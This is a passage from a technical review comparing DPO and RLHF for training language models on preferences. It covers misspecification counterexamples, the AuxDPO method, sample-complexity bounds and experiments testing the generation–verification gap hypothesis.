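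In a counterexample from Shi and colleagues, Left and Right each have a reward of 12, Middle has a reward of 0, β is 1, and θ must stay between −2 and 2. The ideal policy would divide its probability between Left and Right, but no value of θ does that, so RLHF favors one side. At θ = 2, the probabilities are 0.867 for Left, 0.117 for Middle and 0.016 for Right, and the penalized reward rises from 8.0 to 9.9.

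DPO stays at the reference policy. A positive θ gives Left a higher implicit reward than Middle, which fits the labels, but gives Right a lower implicit reward than Middle, which contradicts them. It also predicts that Left beats Right, although they tie. The best compromise is θ = 0, however large the true rewards are.

Online DPO also results in this compromise, even when its labels reflect the true preferences. Shi and colleagues prove this for PILAF, a sampling scheme that chooses pairs to make DPO's gradient resemble that of reinforcement learning. Ordinary sampling from the current policy also leads back to θ = 0 here.

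The example therefore concerns the loss, not the source of the responses. It could explain why PPO might beat online DPO, but not why online DPO beat offline DPO in the matched comparison by Swamy and colleagues. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO and GRPO performed similarly, so the loss may matter little for the models and tasks they tested.

For the opposite case, Shi and colleagues move the restriction from the policy to the reward model, so its score for Middle must be the average of its scores for Left and Right. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so reinforcement learning leaves the reference policy unchanged. DPO can now represent the optimal policy and makes Middle extremely rare.

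### When both classes are too simple

If the reward model and policy classes are both too simple but can express the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO produce the same imperfect policy and perform equally well. Online DPO can outperform both, as Shi and colleagues show by raising Left's reward to 24 in the first example while leaving Right at 12 and Middle at 0.

| Training | Left | Middle | Right | Penalized reward |
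|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or RLHF | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 15.6 |
| Online DPO | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 20.3 |

The labels still favor Right over Middle, which pulls θ down, while comparisons that involve Left pull it up. In a fixed dataset drawn from the reference policy, a third of the informative pairs compare Right with Middle, so offline DPO stops halfway. An online policy produces Right-Middle pairs less often as it shifts towards Left, and at θ = 2 they make up under 2% of the informative pairs. Online sampling thus lets a limited policy fit the responses it actually gives, even if it fits the others poorly.

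This is another reason training on the current model's own responses might help, and the benefit should be smaller for more capable policies. Consistent with this, Tang and colleagues found that the gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed as the policy grew.

But the online learner in this example receives true preferences for its new responses. In same-data training, the labels would come from a reward model that already contains the compromise from offline fitting. If online DPO trained on that model's predicted probabilities, it would reach the same policy as offline DPO. The mechanism therefore can't explain a same-data advantage when the reward and policy classes match.

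If the classes don't match, either RLHF or DPO can do better, sometimes for odd reasons. In one of Shi and colleagues' constructions, Left and Right have a reward of 1 and Middle has 0, but the only available reward model wrongly scores Left above Right. RLHF makes Left more likely, which happens to make Middle less likely, and reaches a penalized reward of 0.73, while DPO stays at 0.67.

In another construction, RLHF does worse than DPO because its reward class is more flexible. The fitted reward ranks the responses correctly but doubles the gaps between their rewards, which has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. The policy then moves too far from the reference policy, though the loss in penalized reward is only about 0.000005. These constructions show that one method can outperform the other, but not that this is common or that the difference is large.

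Shi and colleagues also ask where a reward model should be accurate when it can't be accurate everywhere. They assume the policy class can represent the optimal policy for any reward in the reward class. The gradient of the true objective then matches the gradient of a squared error in the reward gap between two responses, measured on pairs sampled from the policy that the reward model produces. Ordinary reward fitting instead minimizes logistic loss on whatever pairs the dataset contains. The true reward minimizes both losses, but if the reward class is too limited to contain it, the reward model that best predicts the dataset may not produce the best policy. This is a reason to collect new labels as the policy changes.

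### Experiments with GPT-2 Large

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. An existing harmlessness model served as both the true reward and the strong reward model. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer.

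| Policy | Reward model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | RLHF's lead grew with the size of the rewards |
| Weak | Strong | RLHF ahead |
| Strong | Weak | DPO ahead |
| Weak | Weak | DPO ahead |

The results match the theory when one class is weak, and the theory allows either outcome when both are. In the top row, the theory predicts a tie at the optimum, but training may not reach that optimum. DPO's gradient depends on errors in predicted win rates, and these errors become very small when rewards are large. If a response's true lead in reward is 10 and the implicit reward puts it at 5, the true win rate is 99.995% and the predicted one is 99.3%, so DPO corrects the error in reward only slowly.

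These experiments differ from the usual comparison between offline DPO and RLHF. The DPO runs were online, and their labels came from the true reward. When the reward model was weak, DPO therefore had better information about its new responses than RLHF did, so its lead isn't surprising. The RLHF runs also used a regression loss instead of PPO, and Shi and colleagues did not tune the settings extensively.

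### When DPO favors the second-best response

In Shi and colleagues' first example, DPO fails to improve on the reference policy. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can also make the policy worse. They use the same one-parameter policy and uniform reference, but with rewards of 1 for Left, 2 for Right and 0 for Middle. They assume unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, but most of the comparisons are between Left and Middle.

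Left usually beats Middle, so DPO raises θ to fit those comparisons, which also makes Right, the best response, less likely. The table shows the outcome for β = 1 when 90% of comparisons are between Left and Middle and 5% are between each of the other two pairs.

| Policy | Left (reward 1) | Right (reward 2) | Middle (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
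| DPO, 90% Left against Middle | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO as a projection of the true reward onto the implicit rewards the policy can express, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the true reward lies within that set, the weights make no difference. Otherwise, the weights determine which errors DPO makes, and more data in the same proportions won't remove them.

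RLHF with an accurate reward can't lower the average reward in this way, because its policy's KL penalty is never larger than its gain in reward.

The example rules out scarce labels and poor coverage as causes of the failure, because labels are plentiful and no policy can make a response more than three times as likely as the uniform reference does. But the failure does require lopsided data. If both responses in each pair came from the uniform reference policy, the three kinds of comparison would be equally common, and DPO would improve the policy. Real datasets can be lopsided because their creators often choose which responses to compare, and other models may have written the responses.

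RLHF does better than DPO here because Gopalan and colleagues assume that its reward model is accurate. A reward model with the same single parameter would make the same compromise as DPO and lead to the same policy. Like Shi and colleagues' results, the example explains an advantage for RLHF only if the reward model can represent something that the policy's implicit reward can't.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a version of DPO that aims to reach the RLHF policy without a separate reward model. It relies on the fact that only some features of a reward affect a limited policy.

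When β is large, the policy stays close to the reference, and RLHF's choice of θ in the example depends almost entirely on the difference between Left's and Right's rewards. Subtracting 1.5 from both preserves that difference, so rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for Left, Right and Middle lead to almost the same policy as rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0. The one-parameter policy can express this second set as implicit rewards.

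AuxDPO adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset, inside the DPO loss. It allows only offsets that would leave the RLHF policy unchanged. To check this, we multiply each offset by the gradient of its response's log-probability under the reference policy. These products must average to zero. In the example, offsets of 1.5 for Left and Right and 0 for Middle meet this condition. They let the model fit all three kinds of comparison exactly, so the proportions in the data no longer matter. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, for large enough β, AuxDPO's optimum comes as close as desired to RLHF's.

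They tested the method on several small models. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. DPOP is a variant of DPO that penalizes making preferred responses less likely during training.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
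| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

In further tests of how well the models ranked responses, AuxDPO did much better than DPO when only the last block or a small adapter was trainable. The misspecification explanation predicts this, since a model with fewer trainable parameters can represent fewer rewards. But AuxDPO also did clearly better when every parameter was trainable.

The theory doesn't fully explain that lead. A large network has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the gradients for different responses may well be linearly independent. If they are, only offsets of zero meet the restriction exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues enforce the restriction approximately within each batch and stop the offsets from shrinking to zero. The offsets may therefore help for some other reason, such as absorbing noise in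 the labels. The experiments also don't include an RLHF run, so they don't show how much of DPO's disadvantage AuxDPO removes.

### Why token probabilities contain a value function

A reward model scores a complete response, but a policy has to choose each token before it knows how the response will end. The probability of an early token must therefore reflect the quality of everything that might follow. Shi and colleagues write the optimal policy one token at a time:

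π_opt(token | text so far) ∝ π_ref(token | text so far) × exp(q/β)

For the final token, q is the reward of the finished response. For an earlier token, it is

q = β log E[exp(r/β)]

where the expectation averages over the ways in which the reference policy might complete the response. In reinforcement learning, q is a type of value function, because it measures what a choice leads to.

Suppose people want a summary of an accident report to name the cause and care about nothing else. A summary that does so has a reward of 2, and any other has a reward of 0. The reference policy begins half its summaries with "The report" and half with "In short". It goes on to name the cause 90% of the time after "The report" but only 10% of the time after "In short". To keep the example simple, treat the opening and the rest of the summary as one choice each. With β = 1, the optimal policy makes these changes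 in log-probability:

| Summary | Change for the opening | Change for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The report", names the cause | +0.48 | +0.09 | 0.57 |
| "In short", names the cause | −0.94 | +1.51 | 0.57 |
| "The report", omits the cause | +0.48 | −1.91 | −1.43 |
| "In short", omits the cause | −0.94 | −0.49 | −1.43 |

The totals are the implicit rewards, and like the true reward, they depend only on whether the summary names the cause. Their parts depend on the reference policy's probabilities as well as on people's preferences. For example, the optimal policy begins with "The report" 80% of the time, although nobody prefers that opening, because the reference policy is more likely to name the cause after it. A reward model only needs to learn to tell whether a summary names the cause, while the policy needs to learn a different adjustment at each step.

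Swamy and colleagues make the same point about a policy's logits. Rewards, optimal policies and value functions determine one another, but turning a value function into a policy requires only exponentials and normalization, while turning a reward into either one requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. The network DPO trains still has to learn the value function, even though DPO's formula makes the policy look like a reward model.

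Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size, a situation that favors RLHF. Their practical evidence is that developers can get acceptable results with a small reward model but not with a very small policy. This evidence is weak because a policy has to be large to write well, whatever reward it is trained on.

Having to learn a value function also doesn't by itself mean that DPO needs more comparisons. If reward models and policies can express the same functions and both use plain maximum likelihood, they have the same best fits. DPO would need more comparisons only if the learning method could take advantage of the reward's simplicity.

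### A reward with few relevant features

Shi and colleagues prove that such a difference is possible in a task with two-token responses. The first token has d features, only k of which affect the reward. The second token affects the reward through a single feature. They design the features so that the value of what follows the first token depends on all d of the first token's features. The reward model's weights for the first token are therefore mostly zero, while the policy generally needs nonzero weights.

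The theorem concerns the average squared error in the learned reward gaps on the training pairs. The table leaves out constant factors and uses d = 1,000, k = 10 and n = 10 million comparisons.

| Method | Error grows as | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model limited to k nonzero weights | k log d / n | 0.000007 |
| Reward model with a penalty on the size of its weights | √(k log d / n) | 0.0026 |
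| DPO | d / n | 0.0001 |

A reward model with at most k nonzero weights has an error about 14 times smaller than DPO's. Finding those weights exactly may mean searching every possible set of features, and there are about 10^23 ways to choose 10 from 1,000. Penalizing the size of the weights avoids this search, but the guarantee for that method is weaker here than DPO's. Because the guarantee is only an upper bound on its error, the penalized method may do better in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove that it beats DPO.

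For DPO, the theorem also proves that no estimator can do better than d/n in the worst case once n exceeds roughly d² log d (about 7 million in this example). For n that large, the penalized reward model has a weaker guarantee than DPO, so the proved separation relies on the version that may need the impractical search.

The result for the final policies is even narrower. RLHF's shortfall from the optimal policy is at most about √(kd log d / n), while DPO's is at least about d²/n in the worst case. In the example, these bounds show RLHF ahead only between about 7 and 14 million comparisons. With more comparisons, DPO's lower bound falls below RLHF's upper bound, so the bounds no longer show which policy is better.

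### How realistic the assumptions are

Human preferences may depend on few features, but probably not as few as in the example. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of the features from a pretrained network. Llama 3 8B represents text with 4,096 numbers. If preferences depend on the same share of these, the formulas give a reward model an error only about 1.6 to 2.9 times smaller than DPO's, and the constants omitted from the formulas could outweigh this difference.

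The result also depends on the form of the linear model. If one set of features described the whole response, the reward model and the policy would need exactly the same weights and the same amount of data. They differ only when the policy has separate weights for each token and must normalize its probabilities at every step. Real language models generate text this way, which makes the theorem more relevant to them. But the proof covers only two tokens, fixes the second token's weights at their correct values, and uses a dataset in which the second token always repeats the first. Shi and colleagues expect the intuition to hold for longer responses, though their theorems don't directly extend to them.

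Ordinary reward-model training also doesn't limit the number of nonzero weights or use the penalty in the theorem. In Shi and colleagues' linear model, a reward model trained by plain maximum likelihood would have no proven advantage over DPO. The result carries over to neural networks only if gradient descent itself tends to find simple rewards.

Finally, the lower bound for DPO assumes that the dense part of the policy's weights must be learned from comparisons. In the construction, that part depends only on the reference policy and on features and weights that are already known, so a learner could calculate it, but DPO has no step that does so. Reinforcement learning does the equivalent when it samples complete responses and adjusts the probabilities of earlier tokens according to the results. On this account, RLHF has an advantage because it computes the value function, while DPO has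 to estimate it from data. This is consistent with the data processing inequality.

An earlier comparison by Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, is less favorable to RLHF. It also uses linear rewards and policies, but judges policies by their reward without subtracting the KL penalty. Shi and colleagues summarize its results as a statistical error of √(d/n) for RLHF and d/(βn) for DPO. With d = 1,000 and β = 0.1, RLHF has the smaller error below 100,000 comparisons and DPO has the smaller error above that.

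In Nika and colleagues' analysis, RLHF does better than DPO if the reward has far fewer parameters than the policy. Shi and colleagues describe a case where RLHF can do better even if the two have equally many parameters, because few of the reward's parameters matter. Nika and colleagues also consider rewards that the linear class can't represent. RLHF then has an additional error because even the best available reward model doesn't match the true reward, while DPO has one because the best available KL-regularized policy differs from the ideal one.

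### What the experiments can support

To test their argument about limited data, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large both as a reward model and with DPO, using between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. One set of labels marked the better response and another marked the safer one. Each model ranked at least 85% of its training pairs correctly. As the data became scarcer, the reward models outperformed the DPO models on both kinds of label.

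This agrees with the prediction that reward learning needs less data, but it doesn't identify the cause. The experiment didn't measure whether the reward depended on few features or whether the policy struggled to learn a value function. The same result is predicted by Razin and colleagues' explanation that implicit rewards depend too much on particular tokens.

The formulas also imply that the difference in error should shrink as data accumulates. Swamy and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used for summarization, but the gap in win rate between offline and online DPO stayed roughly constant. Win rate isn't a direct measure of reward error, though, and the full dataset may still have been too small for the gap to close.

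Shi and colleagues also cite Swamy and colleagues' narrow-data experiment as evidence that online DPO adds little when the policy class is too simple. In that experiment, online DPO run from the starting policy tied with offline DPO, which fits this reading. But Swamy and colleagues emphasize that an online round after offline DPO still raised the win rate.

Neither outcome is a good test of the theorem about weak policies. The experiment did not establish that the policy was too simple, and its online labels came from a learned reward model, while the theorem assumes true preferences. If the policy's limits had prevented online DPO from helping, they should also have prevented it from helping in the main experiment, which used a Pythia policy of the same size.

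## The generation–verification gap

Ordinary reward-model training contains no instruction to look for simple rewards, but Swamy and colleagues argue that neural networks find them anyway. Of the explanations they tested, they consider this one the best supported. It has three parts:

1. **The task.** For many tasks, the reward is a simpler function than the policy that maximizes it. This is the generation–verification gap.
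2. **Learning.** Networks need fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one, even if the same network could represent both.
3. **Search.** Fitting a reward model therefore selects a fairly simple reward, and reinforcement learning finds the best policy for it. The two stages together consider only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO considers every policy the network can represent.

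A maze illustrates the claim about tasks. A reward model only has to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. It can learn this from a few good routes, each compared with almost any other route. A policy has to choose the right turn at every junction, so its training data must cover every junction. In a language model, the extra thing the policy must learn is the value function contained in its token probabilities.

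The hypothesis can hold even if the network can represent the best policy, because finding that policy may take more comparisons than are available. Shi and colleagues read the hypothesis more narrowly, as a case in which the policy class is too weak to contain the best policy.

### The argument from inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations of good behavior, then trains a policy to maximize it. The classic argument for learning the reward first is that a simple reward should be easier to learn than the behavior it produces. Swamy and colleagues credit this argument to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 paper.

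The classic argument assumes that there are far fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies. Zhang and colleagues prove an error bound for preference learning that grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a learner picks the best-fitting of M candidate functions, one of which is correct. With 95% probability, its average error in predicting preferences is at most 2 log(20M)/n, where n is the number of comparisons. With 10^60 candidates instead of a million, the learner needs about eight times as many comparisons to get the same guarantee.

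This argument fails if the reward model and the policy share an architecture, because M is then the same for both. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that such bounds often predict the behavior of deep networks poorly. They therefore need the claim about learning, which they support with findings about neural networks in general, none of which concerns reward models in particular. For example, gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights, and larger networks often need no more data than smaller ones.

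### Restricting the search to simple rewards

Swamy and colleagues prove a theorem about the search step. Let R_sim be a set of simple rewards. For each reward in the set, take the policy that reinforcement learning would find for it, and call the collection of these policies Π(R_sim). Now define:

- r_sim, the reward in R_sim that best fits the comparisons
- π_RLHF, the policy that reinforcement learning finds for r_sim
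- π_sim, the policy in Π(R_sim) whose implicit reward best fits the comparisons

The theorem is that π_RLHF = π_sim, with β set to 1 and an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. It assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy for r_sim exactly and that the implicit reward of π_sim belongs to R_sim.

The proof is by contradiction. Because reinforcement learning reaches the exact optimum, π_RLHF predicts the labels as well as r_sim does. If π_sim were a different policy, it would have to predict them better. Its implicit reward would then be a member of R_sim that fits the data better than r_sim, which is impossible.

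So DPO would match RLHF if developers could restrict it to Π(R_sim). Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to do that except by fitting a simple reward model and running reinforcement learning on it.

We can see why the restriction might help by returning to the accident reports, where the reference policy usually names the cause after "The report" but rarely after "In short". Suppose labelers make 24 comparisons:

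- Between summaries that open with "The report", the one that names the cause wins 9 times out of 10.
- Between summaries that open with "In short", the one that names the cause wins 8 times out of 10.
- Between summaries that both name the cause, "In short" happens to win 3 times out of 4.

| Policy (β = 1) | Summaries that name the cause |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% |
| Best fit among all rewards | 64% |
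| Best fit among rewards that depend only on the cause | 85% |
| Optimal policy for the true reward | 88% |

A learner that considers every reward fits the 3-to-1 result and favors "In short", so its summaries omit the cause more often. A learner restricted to rewards that depend only on the cause is unaffected by this accidental result. The percentages are the same for RLHF and DPO if both consider the same rewards. According to the hypothesis, RLHF in practice behaves more like the learner in the third row and DPO more like the one in the second.

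The theorem holds for any subset of the rewards R_sim, not only a subset of simple ones. If R_sim contains all the rewards, the result is the earlier equivalence between the two methods. If labelers did prefer "In short", restricting the rewards to R_sim would make the policy worse. The hypothesis therefore depends on evidence that people's preferences are simple and that reward-model training finds simple functions.

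### Whether judging is simpler than producing

Many problems in computer science have solutions that are quick to check, but no known method finds those solutions quickly. One example is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits each point once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route quickly, but finding one in a large network can require an enormous search. The class NP contains problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P contains those it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ.

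*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) constructs a similar case in text generation, where checking whether a string is acceptable is fast but generating an acceptable one is NP-hard, even though the underlying model gives every string nonzero probability.

These results are about worst-case computing time, while the hypothesis is about how many comparisons a learner needs. Having a checker also doesn't make good responses easy to find. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any checker can be turned into a generator by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the gap lies in how much searching this takes. If the starting policy gives a good response 1% of the time, it takes about 100 tries. If it does so one time in a billion, even a perfect reward model helps little without some way to guide the search.

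For some tasks, producing an answer is easier than checking one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of naming two graphs that have different structures. One can produce an answer by drawing two graphs with different numbers of edges. Checking someone else's answer can be much harder, because two graphs with the same number of edges may be the same graph drawn differently. In general, producing an answer gets easier as the share of acceptable answers grows. A forum post has many acceptable summaries, so we can't use complexity theory to determine whether summarizing is harder than judging summaries.

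#### Learning to check facts before stating them

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how the two abilities develop as a network learns. They fine-tuned four families of open models, at two sizes each, on statements of invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The training data contained no questions. In every family, the models learned to tell right answers from wrong ones before they could give the right answer themselves.

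More training usually closed the gap, though the smaller Phi-4 model still had one at the end. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to give the answers collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly.

This is fairly direct evidence that a network can learn to judge answers from less exposure than it needs to produce them. The gap's closing also fits Swamy and colleagues' prediction that RLHF's advantage would disappear with unlimited comparisons. However, answering a yes-or-no question requires less knowledge, since picking one name out of 1,000 takes about ten times as much information. The same network also did both tasks, so the experiment doesn't compare a reward model with a policy.

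Davidson and colleagues distinguish these factual gaps from computational ones, as in finding a Hamiltonian cycle, and from aesthetic ones, in which people recognize quality they couldn't produce. Summaries seem closest to the aesthetic kind, which is the hardest to measure because quality has no objective standard.

#### Small reward models

Swamy and colleagues used reward models of different sizes to pick the best of N summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. Larger policies, however, wrote better summaries, so size seems to matter more for writing summaries than for judging them.

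But the data could also explain why larger reward models didn't help. If the human comparisons are too few or too inconsistent to teach finer distinctions, adding parameters won't help. The candidate summaries may also have been too similar for a better reward model to make a difference, because the researchers sampled them at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model choose its most likely words nearly every time.

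Larger judges have helped on other tasks, including best-of-16 selection in Ivison and colleagues' experiments and story writing in Raychev and colleagues'. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes training judges to reward a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics. Training improved a 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by 10% but hardly improved a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The policy improved no more with the trained small judge than with the same judge before training. These results show that a small model can't always learn to judge well, even in mathematics. They don't measure how complicated the reward is, because larger judges also have more knowledge from their earlier training.

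### Whether reward models learn simpler functions

Zhang and colleagues tested the claim about learning by taking comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and choosing the "preferred" response in each pair at random. They then trained a reward model and a DPO policy on this data for three passes, starting both from the same 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia checkpoint.

The DPO policy memorized the random labels almost perfectly, and its predictions of the real preferences got worse. The reward model's loss stayed at the level of random guessing on both the random and the real labels. The hypothesis requires a learner that resists memorizing noise and so would not fit the accidental 3-to-1 result in the accident-report example.

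Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the last layer. In this model, that layer has about 2,000 parameters in the reward model and about 103 million in the policy. They conclude that policies can express more preference functions than reward models, even when the rest of the network is the same.

The learning rate may have exaggerated the contrast. Both models trained at 10⁻⁵, the rate Zhang and colleagues used for reward models in their main experiments but ten times the rate they used for policies. The test also covered only three passes, so it doesn't show what each model could eventually learn. The reward model's other layers, which contain most of the network's parameters, were all trainable too.

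If the last layer is the main cause, the advantage doesn't depend on the task, and reward models would resist noise just as well where producing a good response is as easy as judging one. The experiment therefore supports the claim that reward models learn simpler functions, but not the claim that RLHF's advantage requires a generation–verification gap.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the separate reward model contributes by running iterative DPO twice, once with labels from a reward model and once with labels from a policy's implicit reward.

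| Method | Labels for fresh responses | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | None | 63.3% |
| Iterative DPO | Implicit reward | 66.8% |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model, winner only | 72.7% |
| Iterative DP3O | Reward model, probabilities | 74.3% |

Fresh responses raised the win rate by 3.5 points even without a separate reward model. Adding a reward model raised it by another 5.9 points, which is over 60% of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. Lin and colleagues found a similar split with a different model and dataset. Both results fit the hypothesis, but also any other explanation of why reward models rank responses better.

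### Tasks without a gap

If a generation–verification gap causes RLHF's advantage, removing the gap should remove the advantage. Swamy and colleagues tested this by simplifying the policy's task and, in a separate experiment, by making the reward more complicated. In each case they trained a policy with offline DPO, fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, and added an online round. The same kind of online round had added 4.5 to 9.6 points to the win rate on ordinary summaries.

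#### Two-word summaries

A one-token response requires no planning. Converting the reward into the best policy takes only exponentials and normalization, so learning the policy should be about as hard as learning the reward. Swamy and colleagues came close to this case by asking for two-word summaries, with a limit of five tokens instead of 53. GPT-4o wrote the pairs of summaries, chose the winners and judged the final policies.

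The online round improved the win rate by at most about one point. With 6,000 test posts, the sampling error for a single run is about 0.65 points, so the true gain could be zero.

The hypothesis predicts this result, but so do some rival explanations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^249 possible responses of 53 tokens and about 3 × 10^23 of five tokens. Only a tiny fraction of the five-token responses would make sensible summaries, so a large dataset can represent those much better than it can represent sensible 53-token summaries. A short response also gives the policy less text in which to drift from its training data. Another possibility is that offline DPO left little room for improvement.

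One detail does favor the hypothesis. Another model wrote the training pairs, so if the main problem were training on unfamiliar responses, offline DPO should have been at a disadvantage and an online round would have helped. The online round barely improved the results.

The result also bears on the idea that implicit rewards depend too much on particular words. Razin and colleagues proved that this can happen even with one-token responses, so on their account a reward model could still have an advantage on two-word summaries. That advantage would be small if the roughly 93,000 training pairs contained most of the words the policy used.

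#### Matching a reference summary

The second test used ROUGE-L as the reward, which scores a summary by how many words it shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference. Suppose the reference is "girlfriend moved out after argument about money". The summary "girlfriend left following a fight over finances" shares only one word with it and scores 0.14. "Girlfriend moved out after dinner" shares four and scores 0.67, although it leaves out why she left.

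Swamy and colleagues reason that a perfect judge would need to have memorized the reference summary for every post. Such a judge could also produce the best possible summary by copying the reference, so judging and producing would be equally hard. As they predicted, the online round did not improve the score. A second pass of offline DPO improved the score slightly, so the policy had not yet reached its limit.

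This test separates the explanations less well than the two-word summaries do:

- **The reward model lacked the information it needed.** It saw the post and the summary but not the reference, so for a new post it had to guess which words a person had used. Any explanation that depends on an accurate reward model predicts no gain in this case.
- **The offline pairs were unusually good.** They were the best and worst of 25 samples from the starting model, ranked without error. In the main experiment, only the online run had pairs chosen in this way.
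- **The reward depended on exact words.** If reward models do better because they respond to meaning instead of wording, they should lose that advantage under ROUGE-L.

A cleaner test would include the reference summary in the prompt. The reward model could then learn to score summaries accurately, and the policy could learn to copy the reference. The hypothesis would still predict no gain from online training, while an explanation based on gaps in the data would allow for a gain.

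#### Different amounts of data

Swamy and colleagues also trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the human comparisons. Online DPO kept a lead of roughly 10 to 12 points over offline DPO. The lead was six points in their main experiment, although the online run started from the supervised model there too. They don't explain the difference.

The hypothesis predicts that the lead would vanish with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the policy directly. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the dataset is still far too small for this to happen, and that reward models grow more complicated as data is added but remain simpler than their best policies. This may be true, but then the hypothesis is compatible with either a constant or a shrinking lead.

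Two of the other results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis than the paper suggests. If policies do badly because they need more examples than reward models do, a reward model could supply the missing examples by labeling more responses. But nearly tripling the online training set barely changed the win rate. One possible reply is that the policy had already learned everything the reward model could teach it.

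The other result is that offline DPO and online DPO from the starting model tied on the narrow dataset. Swamy and colleagues call this unsurprising because the reward model was only relabeling the same kind of samples. But the task was still ordinary summarization, with the same gap between judging summaries and producing them, so learning through a reward model should have helped.

#### Training a model to judge

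In a related case, the policy's own task is verification. *Aletheia* (2026) compares methods for training language models to judge computer programs, scoring each model by how well it picks the best of several candidates. Online GRPO beat offline DPO by 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.65 points at 14 billion.

So online training can have a large advantage even when the policy's job is to judge. This is consistent with the hypothesis, because the models reason in text before giving a verdict, and writing sound reasoning can be much harder than checking the verdict. The comparison also doesn't hold the data fixed, since online training gets new information about each response from the checker.

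### Judging without being able to produce

If producing a good response is harder than judging one, a DPO policy, which has to do both, might be a worse judge than a reward model. Swamy and colleagues use this idea to explain why reward models ranked held-out summaries more accurately than DPO policies did, and suggest that the policy has to learn something more complicated. Razin and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against part of the hypothesis.

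Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can judge perfectly without being able to produce. Suppose each response to a prompt is either correct or incorrect, and the reference policy gives a correct one with probability p. Multiply the probability of every correct response by exp(δ/β), leave the others alone, and rescale so that everything sums to 1. The implicit reward of every correct response is now exactly δ above that of every incorrect one, so the new policy ranks every such pair correctly. But its chance of producing a correct response is at most

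p × exp(δ/β)

With p = 10⁻¹², δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the policy produces a correct response about once in 45 million attempts even though it never makes a mistake as a judge.

A policy's abilities to generate and to judge responses are still connected. If its implicit reward puts every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one, its odds of giving a correct response must be at least exp(δ/β) times those of the reference policy, where β is the KL penalty. At δ = 1 and β = 0.05, this factor is about 485 million, enough to raise a probability of one in a billion to about one in three. How much a policy's responses improve as it learns to judge therefore depends on the margin, the KL penalty and the reference policy's odds of giving a correct response.

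#### The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the result on Hamiltonian cycles, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Each prompt described a network of points that contained at least one such cycle. The preferred response listed the points in an order that formed a cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that didn't.

| | Reward model | DPO policy |
|---|---|---|
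| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on new pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | – | 0 |

The policy ranked new pairs slightly better than the reward model did, but it produced no correct cycles, even for the networks it had trained on.

This result is evidence against the claim that having to generate makes a policy a worse judge. Finding a Hamiltonian cycle is a standard example of a problem much harder to solve than to check, so if the claim were right in general, the implicit reward should have done badly here. The lower accuracy of implicit rewards on summaries and chat therefore needs another explanation, such as the implicit rewards' dependence on particular words.

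The experiment is a weaker test of the hypothesis's claim that reward models need fewer examples. Both models were close to perfect, so a difference in how quickly they learned would no longer be visible. Training both on progressively smaller datasets would show whether the reward model needs fewer examples to reach that level.

Razin and colleagues accept that generation–verification gaps may still cause differences between policies trained with DPO and RLHF, even if they don't cause the difference in ranking accuracy. Their experiment illustrates how DPO could fall short, because the policy learned everything the comparisons tested without learning to do the task. Tang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem, where the offline policies that ranked responses best did not write the best ones.

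But the experiment doesn't show that RLHF would do better, because Razin and colleagues didn't train a policy against their reward model. If that model had scored every correct cycle exactly δ above every other response, the optimal policy under the same KL penalty would have been the one constructed in the proof, which hardly ever produces a cycle. Reinforcement learning would also have to sample a correct cycle before it could reinforce one.

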